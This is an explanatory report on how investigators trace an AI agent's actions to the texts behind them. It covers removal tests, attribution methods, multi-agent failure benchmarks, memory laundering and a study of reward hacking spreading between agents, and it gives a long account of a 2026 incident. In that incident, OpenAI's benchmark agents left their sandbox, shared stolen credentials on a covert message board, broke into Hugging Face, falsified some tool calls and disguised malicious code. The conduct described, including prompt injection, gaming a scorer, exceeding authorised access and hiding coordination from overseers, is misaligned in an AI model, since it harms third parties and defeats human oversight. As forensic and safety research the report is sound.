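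A text can also count as the originating prompt because it made this run differ from another. If an agent reads supplier pages every day and uploads a private file only after reading one of them, the unusual text on that page made the difference. The answer depends on the comparison, because if the other run is from a day when the agent read no pages, the request to read one made the difference.

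Finally, a text can authorise an action, but only if its author is entitled to order the action and its words cover it. Such a text may have little influence on the action's details.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured how far the text that influences an agent's action can differ from the text that authorises it. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may give Alice's account number or let the agent look it up with a banking tool. The payment is identical and authorised either way, but when the agent looks up the number, the payment depends heavily on text from outside the user's prompt.

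The researchers built 24 matched cases of this kind. To score an action, they removed the user's request and the outside text in turn and measured how much each supported the action. A lower score meant relatively more support from outside text, which some security systems treat as a sign of prompt injection. Moving the required value from the user's message to the tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

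The researchers also tested payments to Mallory, whom the user had not chosen. These scored lower than the authorised payments, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score contains some information about attacks. But the harmless change of source changed the score more. When they set the threshold to flag no authorised action, it caught 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

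The researchers constructed these cases and supplied the unauthorised actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. The result still matters to an investigator because it means that a web page can strongly influence a tool call without the call exceeding the user's wishes. The investigator has to check that separately by comparing the call with what the user asked for.

Even questions about influence need to be specific. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an action that contains a reservation ID. An auditor might ask which policy led the agent to choose the tool it used, or where the ID came from. These questions lead back to different parts of the history.

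### Removing a passage and running the model again

The most direct way to test whether a passage influenced an action is to rerun the model on the same context without that passage and see whether it still takes the action. Models can respond differently to the same context, so the test needs several runs with the passage and several without it.

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to send a file of confidential prices to an outside address, and the agent sends it. An investigator who has the saved context runs three versions 20 times each, in a copy of the system where nothing can really leave:

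| Version | Runs in which the agent sent the file |
|---|---|
| Original request and original page | 17 of 20 |
| Original request, with the hidden instruction removed from the page | 0 of 20 |
| No request to read the page, so the page never enters the context | 0 of 20 |

If the hidden instruction made no difference, the chance that all 17 uploads would fall in the first group would be about 1 in 78 million, so the instruction clearly influenced the agent. But the agent might still sometimes send the file without it. If the true rate were 14%, 20 runs would still produce no uploads about one time in 20.

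The request to read the page also passes the removal test, so both texts are necessary conditions, at least as far as 20 runs can show. The hidden instruction made the difference between this case and an ordinary visit to the same page. Neither text authorised the upload, because the user asked only for a summary and the page's author had no right to the prices. An investigator who ran only the first and third versions might conclude that the user's request caused the leak, which would be true but very misleading.

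The third version removes both the request and the page. A fourth version could keep the page in the context and replace the request with an unrelated one. If the agent still sent the file, the original request probably mattered only because it brought the page in.

Results are often less clear. Suppose the agent had sent the file in 5 of 20 runs without the hidden instruction, perhaps because the user had earlier mentioned sharing prices with the supplier. If those rates are accurate, at most 5 of the 17 uploads with the instruction would have happened anyway, so the instruction was needed for at least 12, or 71%. This gives a reasonable estimate for the original incident, but the investigator couldn't be certain that the instruction was needed in that case.

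Reading a finished transcript shows only that a piece of text and a behaviour occurred together. To test whether the text caused the behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the agent and its surroundings to the moment before the action, changing only the part of the history in question, and continuing from there. They argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with such a test, or with a method that such tests have validated.

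Deleting a passage also shortens the context, which might affect the model. One remedy is to substitute harmless text of the same length. Another kind of test changes only the apparent source of the text. In the invented example, an investigator could move the hidden instruction into the user's message to learn how much its place in a web page mattered.

An investigator can't check a restored system just by comparing two restored copies, because both can differ from the original run in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program instead of a model to choose the actions. Restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states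 had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

The investigator also has to choose what to hold fixed in the rerun. If the hidden instruction had led the agent to create a file, and the agent later acted on that file, deleting the instruction but keeping the file would measure only part of the instruction's effect. To measure all of it, the investigator would have to start the rerun before the agent read the page.

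### Scoring every passage

A long context may contain hundreds of passages, and an investigator may not suspect any particular one. Context attribution methods score each passage by its influence on a response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that later researchers still use for comparison.

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model then is to produce the original response. It uses these results to fit a simple formula:

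log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *p* is the probability of the original response, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stays in the context and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *wᵢ* is that sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement, so fewer removals are needed. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

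Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences that led the model to make a statement from those that merely support it. A model might misread a sentence and make a false claim that nothing in the context supports, and their method, ContextCite, is designed to find that sentence. When they planted prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

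The formula adds up separate effects, but passages can also work together or duplicate each other. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, explain how this defeats simpler methods. The following scores are for two passages, A and B, where 1 means that the response depends entirely on the passage and 0 means that the passage appears to have no effect:

| Situation | Score from removing one passage | Score from using one passage alone | Shapley value |
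|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough to produce the response | 0 for each | 1 for each | ½ for each |
| The response needs both A and B | 1 for each | 0 for each | ½ for each |

A passage's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the probability of the response when the passages are added to an empty context in every possible order. It handles both situations, but the number of orders grows extremely fast with the number of passages, so researchers have to sample them.

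TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until only single passages remain. To test it, the researchers hid the same instruction five times in documents that averaged about 10,000 to 18,000 words. In a second test, they added five false documents to the material that a model searched for answers. Each method had to name the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. The figures show the share of those passages that really contained the attack, across three datasets per test:

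| Method | Hidden instructions | False documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 24–34% |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 61–74% |
| ContextCite | 72–90% | 74–83% |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 78–89% |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because four copies of the instruction always remained. An attacker could deliberately repeat an instruction to defeat this test, so an investigator who finds one suspicious passage should search for others like it before running a removal test.

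TracLLM's high figures also depend on having five copies to find. With only one hidden instruction, its five choices included 93% of the affected passages, but only 24% of the choices were correct, so an investigator would have to examine all five. When two texts jointly produced the wrong answer, TracLLM found 95% of the affected passages, compared with 14% for a method that tests each passage alone.

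Asking a model to name its own sources is much faster but easy to manipulate. An instruction not to cite the passage reduced GPT-4o's share of correct citations from 74% to 56% on one dataset.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for text that looks like an injection. It splits the material wherever the meaning shifts, uses a specially trained detector to find the pieces that contain instructions, and then looks nearby for data that doesn't fit the surrounding text. It doesn't need access to the model that was attacked, which is useful when a vendor runs that model. In the paper's tests, it located injected prompts considerably better than attribution scores did, partly because an injection can make a model fail at its proper task without completing the attacker's, which makes the scores less informative.

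PromptLocate can identify an attempted injection, but it doesn't measure whether the text influenced the model. It also wouldn't suit cases where an ordinary sentence misled the agent, such as an outdated command in a README. It makes sense to use PromptLocate to find suspicious passages and then removal tests to check their effects.

TracLLM and ContextCite were tested mainly on written answers, while an investigator usually needs to explain a tool call many steps into an agent's run. They also work best with the probability of the original response, which a vendor may not provide. When it was unavailable, Wang, Zou and colleagues used the similarity between texts instead.

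### Finding the decisive step in a team's failure

When several agents work together, an investigator may first need to find the step where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether software can find that step in 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

The benchmark counts an agent's mistake as the decisive error if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The annotators judged from the logs what would have happened, without rerunning the systems with corrections. Three experts spent about 84 hours on this and marked between 15% and 30% of their first answers as uncertain.

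The best methods in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) reports identifying the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% for teams that an algorithm had assembled. In its system, a model draws a graph of which steps reused material from earlier ones. A model then follows the graph backwards and checks each link against the log. Its answer was within three steps of the right one in 84% of cases.

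Better models account for much of the improvement. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of these cases by reading only the plain log. On the benchmark's other part, which uses a more realistic team designed by people, the graph method was right in only 17 of 58 cases (29.3%). That equalled the best earlier results, though the sample is small.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that the position of the labelled step can also distort the scores, because a method may do well by guessing where in the log errors usually fall. It therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position. It also notes that other researchers doubt whether a failure always has a single decisive step.

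A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors instead of annotators' guesses. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent cases when testing its own system because methods already solve nearly all of them. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this doesn't mean that investigators can reliably explain single-agent failures.

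Even a method with a perfect score on these benchmarks would give an investigator only part of the answer, because the labels identify an agent and a step. If a web page misled the agent, the page's author is not one of the possible labels, and the investigator still has to trace the faulty step to the text that caused it.

### Causes that cross sessions

That text may have started in another session. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) describes how information can pass between sessions through files, database rows, job queues and memory without any record of its source. He calls one result "semantic laundering". In his example, a secret enters the system as `config.secret`. A later session summarises it in neutral language for a weekly digest, and another session sends it out as an attachment to a status update. Neither session marks the text as coming from a protected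 file.

The final session might contain only a routine request and a routine-looking digest. A removal test there could show that the digest mattered, but the investigator would have to find the session that wrote the digest and start again. (The term has a second meaning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) explains that Romanchuk and Bondar use it for a poorly supported claim that becomes acceptable after passing through a trusted interface.)

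Azarafrooz tested whether a model could detect attacks spread over several sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another received every incoming prompt in order. Both lost roughly half their ability to find attacks when no single session revealed the attack. The second detector missed attacks even though all the prompts fitted easily into its context. A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two parts, and used models from one company. An investigator working after the event has an advantage over these detectors, because the investigator can search for the leaked data.

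Saving text to memory can change its apparent author as well as its wording. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can read something on an outside page and save it as the user's own preference or history. Suppose a supplier's page states reports should go to a certain upload site, and the agent saves the note "User sends reports to this site". A month later, it uploads a confidential report there, and the memory file seems to show that the user wanted this. To find the real source, an investigator would look for the tool call that wrote the note, then examine what the agent had read just before it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes a similar loss of sources within one long session, when the harness replaces older context with a summary.

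Operators can make tracing easier by labelling each memory when the agent saves it. The system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assigns a trust level according to how the text arrived, so a web page gets a lower level than a user's message. A program can't give a memory it saves a higher trust level than its own. The label is evidence of where the text came from, but it doesn't show whether the text is true.

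Source labels have to stay with the text when it moves. In a test reported in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), source labels protected an agent from a false claim on a web page. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool that had read the page, the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed when the claim kept the page's low trust level. It would help an investigator even more if each memory also carried the identifier of the session and tool result it came from.

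### When a teammate's work changes an agent's behaviour

An agent can influence a peer without telling it to do anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade the agents to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. If an agent couldn't complete the task properly, it was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

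When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted the same cheating code in the shared file and changed one detail at a time. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The accepted or rejected label clearly mattered, but the code probably did too, since it showed agents a way to pass an otherwise impossible test.

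These experiments are large-scale removal tests. The task and the rule against cheating stayed the same, so neither explains why an agent cheated in one version and not in another. The shared file made the difference, and its contents came from at least two sources, the teammate that wrote the code and the checking program that marked it "accepted". Nothing in the file authorised the cheating. The file could cause cheating without containing instructions, so an investigator who looked only for instructions would miss the cause.

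The influence sometimes lasted beyond the first task. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, even though its shared file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests that most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation remaining in the context.

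In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. By the third round, an agent might have copied a neighbour that had copied another agent, so an investigator would need every agent's code from every round to trace the cheat to its source.

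The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. To find out whether a teammate's work influenced an agent in a real incident, an investigator would have to rerun the same model with the shared file as it was at the time, including its labels, then again without the teammate's entry.

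## When the victim holds the actions and the operator holds the prompts

To rerun a model or score the passages in its context, an investigator needs the session record, which stays with whoever runs the agent. If the agent acts on another organisation's computers, the victim usually has only the system record. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week, Hugging Face had a log of the attack but couldn't name the attacker. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face.

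The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

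Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the incident to an autonomous system of AI agents. It describes many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently run by a harness made for security research. But it does not identify the operator, and the company could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open one that anyone could run.

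Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, which contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face reports finishing in hours what would usually take days.

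OpenAI had come forward by the time Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's animated replay of the log, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 and shows a spike on 11 July.

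Much of this detail came from a code sandbox on the internet, outside Hugging Face, that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While shutting down the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox and matched them to its own platform logs. This gave the company an unusually good record for a victim, including shell commands and submissions to the benchmark, but no prompts. The total of 17,600 actions includes only those Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

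The timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular, but OpenAI's transcripts later showed that about 700 agents took part. Many agents working through one sandbox, often with the same stolen credentials, could easily look like a single attacker.

Hugging Face also had to correct its post to say that Modal, the cloud provider hosting the sandbox, was not hacked (Fortune, 2026). One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the public. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the attribution to third parties. The ExploitGym maintainers, for example, had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. Other investigators could also blame the wrong organisation, since a log entry that leads to a hosting company doesn't show which customer's software was involved.

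### What OpenAI had already noticed

The following table shows what each company knew at the time, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert about network scanning to an ExploitGym run, and lets the run continue |
| 5–6 July | | Finds that agents have taken control of its package server, and replaces the server |
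| 7 July | | Resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 9–13 July | Logs record the attack; the company cuts off access on 13 July | Transcripts of the attack accumulate |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without naming an operator | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Traces a new alert to an ExploitGym run, but sees no connection with Hugging Face |
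| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its involvement publicly |

The package server supplied agents with software, but since May agents had also been using it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, and the responders who investigated the alert on 27 June saw it too. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand how significant these messages were. So the evidence was split within OpenAI as well as between the two companies.

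The transcripts were of little use until somebody had a reason to search them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents after 7 July, and a single transcript could run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The company suspected so little that on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, even though it had the evidence that could identify the attacker.

The alert of 19 July came from agents' later activity against OpenAI's own research systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Without that activity, the link between the companies might have taken much longer to find.

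### The clues that joined the two investigations

While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that agents had been storing files in an account at a company it calls "Organization 1". On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its systems.

The overlap was suggestive but not conclusive, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. According to OpenAI, the match meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

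Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1. The hostname was especially useful because it pointed to a particular operator. An outsider might not recognise the name of an internal server, but OpenAI's staff would. It is hard to explain why all three clues would appear in both investigations unless the two were looking at the same activity.

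This is the same kind of content matching that AgentSight uses on a single computer, with a credential, hostname or account name in place of a file path. It identified the company whose agents had carried out the attack, but it did not connect any of the 17,600 actions to a particular agent, tool call or prompt. Somebody had to search the transcripts to make those connections.

Some of the evidence belonged to neither company. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, began when the team behind the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. The team searched public web services for traces of the agents and found scripts stored there in pieces. One script was designed to scan Hugging Face's internal network. Another referred to OpenAI's package server, so an internal server again helped to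 identify the operator.

The investigators eventually decoded more than 80,000 stored items. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched artifacts from its own investigation, but it had not known about this collection, which was still public two months after the attack. The 80,000 items can't be compared directly with the 17,600 actions, because a stored script shows only that an agent tried or planned to run it, and agents may have stored the same script more than once.

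The two companies could compare findings on 20 July only because Hugging Face had already detected and investigated the attack. A victim that hasn't noticed an attack depends on the operator to recognise the breach and report it.

### Why one prompt could not explain one action

Even after OpenAI had identified its agents, investigators could not simply look up the prompt behind each action. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) show why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine its transcripts and the messages that agents had left for one another.

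As far as the reviewers could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Each agent had instructions to attack one specified program through one specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it used another method. An investigator who took the last user message as the originating prompt would therefore trace the attack to hundreds of prompts that ruled out the methods the agents used.

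Some agents clearly understood the limits of their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The reviewers found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. The instructions were still necessary for the attack, since no agent would have been running without a task. Many of the tasks were also impossible to complete by the permitted method. OpenAI had not intended this, but it pushed agents to look for other ways to get a passing score.

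The more immediate influence came from other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The attack grew out of several contributions:

- On the morning of 9 July, an agent came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials.
- About a day later, another agent found working credentials and posted them.
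- Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to obtain files from a Hugging Face server. A third agent repeated this and posted instructions, and hundreds more joined in.
- That afternoon, another agent managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the coordinators who assigned work to the others.

Suppose an investigator wants to explain a command that one of the late-joining agents ran that evening. The agent's context might contain its original task, the posted credentials, the instructions and an assignment from a coordinator. The request of 9 July may also have mattered, even if this agent never read it. But removing that request might not have prevented the attack, because other agents had been asking for material hosted on Hugging Face since 8 July.

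Assignments could also pass through several agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, the reviewers found that nine had received work from a single coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries. Even with the transcripts, they could not always establish who had assigned what. They think one agent told another to look for credentials, because the second agent's reasoning mentions reporting back to the first, but they aren't sure.

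Many agents joined the attack without needing an assignment. Of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most newcomers, only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason, according to an AI classifier. Others read about the attack on the board and decided it might be useful. Vaid similarly found that agents can copy a teammate's behaviour without being told to.

Credentials were also a poor way to identify individual agents. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, so a valid login could have come from any of them. It removed this credential from new workloads before the attack, but the agents soon created the same problem at Hugging Face by posting stolen credentials on the board. Hugging Face's logs could show that a stolen credential was in use, but not which of the agents that had read the post was using it. Delegated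 tokens that name the agent would help trace authorised access, but not access with credentials that agents steal.

An agent could also benefit from the attack without touching Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI describes one agent that read results other agents had collected and placed in a public dataset. Its transcript contained data from Hugging Face's production systems, but those systems would have no record of any action by that agent.

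The reviewers couldn't test these influences by rerunning the agents with a message removed. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the reviewers had no access to it. Even with the model, a faithful rerun would have required the state of the message board at the time, and perhaps hundreds of other agents still adding to it.

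### How the reviewers traced messages to agents

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report. The reviewers state that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

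The reviewers had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. At first, OpenAI had supplied only about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, all selected because they contained signs of the attack. To find out how much was missing, the reviewers randomly sampled messages from the board and searched these transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that this collection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

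OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. The reviewers drew another random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact tool call that had written 93 of them, identified the agent behind six more, and could not trace the remaining one.

This worked well because most messages contained distinctive text. The reviewers could search for that text instead of relying on the time or name in the message. Names were less dependable because any agent could post under another's. Late in the attack, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429.

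The reviewers sometimes found the agent behind a message but not the tool call. In some of these cases, the transcript ended before the message appeared. In others, the message fell in a period that the transcript lost when the agent's container restarted. One message came from a background script that kept posting for hours after the tool call that started it. The reviewers concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it.

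These estimates seem reasonable but, with a sample of 100, not very precise. Finding 93 of the 100 tool calls is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The test also covers only messages on the main board, not the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log. The reviewers relied on the two companies' own timelines for some technical details of the attack.

About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or result was not always the real one. As far as the reviewers could tell, the falsified calls were all small tests.

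### Reconstructing the missing times

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it couldn't recover them all in the time available. The missing times made it difficult to order events from different agents or compare them with Hugging Face's timeline.

The reviewers looked for entries in the agents' transcripts that happened to show the time, such as the output of the `date` command or a dated response from a web server. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every entry took equally long. If entry 100 showed 10:00 and entry 120 showed 10:10, entry 110 would get the time 10:05. The estimate would be wrong if one slow command had taken eight of those ten minutes.

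To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to be close together, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a separate check. The reviewers had found times for ten of them in the transcript, and these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten had estimated times, which were right to within a few minutes. Twenty actions are too few to reveal rare large errors, and the reviewers expect that some estimates are off by hours.

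This is accurate enough to show that the attack grew quickly on 11 July, which agrees with the spike in Hugging Face's log, but much too imprecise to match single actions by time. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions took place over about 108 hours, an average of 2.7 a minute. If an estimated time could be wrong by three minutes either way, about 16 actions would fit it on average, and more during the busiest hours. An investigator would also need to match the commands.

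### Relying on AI agents to read the transcripts

The three reviewers could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts, classified the behaviour they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers checked selected passages themselves.

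The analysis agents made errors that took the reviewers some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear.

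The choice of model is another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The reviewers found no case where it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one. An investigator in a similar position could have another company's model repeat part of the analysis, if the operator allowed it to see the transcripts.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The reviewers could check who wrote a message against the text of a tool call. It is harder to check why an agent joined the attack, and the two main accounts of the incident disagree about the reason.

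### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks themselves. This was a reasonable inference because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI's technical report gives a broadly similar explanation, in which the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

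Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that learning how the scorer worked mattered more. The scorer was the program that would decide whether an agent had passed. They argued mainly that many agents had little use for a stolen solution. These agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible by the permitted method. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents as a group had also worked out how to produce the correct final answers anyway.

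The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit those answers. They got this belief from the published paper about ExploitGym. The reviewers understand that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Someone who knew only how the real scorer worked would have had trouble guessing this motive. The paper is also one of the texts that led to the attack, although it contained no instructions for the agents.

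The reviewers had an analysis agent read the reasoning of the 100 agents mentioned earlier, which joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and classify the reasons it found. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
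| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons are almost equally common, so the table alone only slightly favours the reviewers' account. The gap was wider when agents were classified by their main motive, with about 60% seeking to understand the scorer and about 30% seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The reviewers had no time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. The sample also comes from a single hour, before agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents that joined later may have had other reasons.

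An agent that downloaded records of earlier test runs might have wanted to copy a solution, or to find out which runs had passed and why, and Hugging Face's log would contain the same download in both cases. Swarm traces reports that agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information on their evaluation. These searches fit the reviewers' account slightly better, though an agent might look for solutions in Slack too.

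Some agents had more specific reasons. One coordinator thought Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack, and it seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection. Others joined without a clear plan, because they might find something useful to share with the group. There may be no single motive that explains what all 700 agents did.

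On balance, the reviewers' account is better supported. They could read the agents' reasoning, and their explanation is consistent with the agents already having the answers. The 60% figure is much less certain than the general conclusion.

Schneier asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The agents' motives would probably not help much in answering this. A prosecutor would need to know what people at OpenAI knew and intended, and the company's response to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July would be more relevant to that than anything the agents wrote.

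## How records are lost, altered and protected

Wijk and colleagues could trace most of the message board's contents because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts when the reviewers arrived, two to five weeks after the attack. On an ordinary developer's computer, some of the equivalent records might have been gone by then. Most records are lost routinely, when programs delete old logs or operators discard containers. But the user, a script or the agent can also change a record, so an investigator has to check whether the surviving records are complete and genuine.

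### Records that disappear in ordinary use

OpenClaw treats each kind of record differently, as Gruber and Hilgert found:

| Record | What OpenClaw does with it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime log | Deletes files older than 24 hours | The transcript, without the `runId` that groups the calls in one run |
| Transcript of a deleted session | Adds `.deleted` and a time to the file name, and removes the session from the index | The full text |
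| Register entry for a subagent | Removes it when the subagent finishes, or 60 minutes after creation by default | The subagent's transcript and the parent's `sessions_spawn` call |
| Older part of a long conversation | Replaces it with a summary in the model's context | The original messages, in the transcript |
| Earlier settings | Keeps backup copies with the time of the last change | An approximate history of models and permissions |

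OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours only when the program starts or somebody changes the logging settings. A gateway that has run for two weeks without either may still have two weeks of logs, and an investigator who restarts it could delete most of them. Many Linux systems also empty `/tmp`, where these logs are kept, when they reboot. It is safer to copy everything before touching the program.

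The text of a deleted transcript may still be on the disk, even if the user believes the conversation is gone. An investigator who opens only the sessions listed in the index will miss it.

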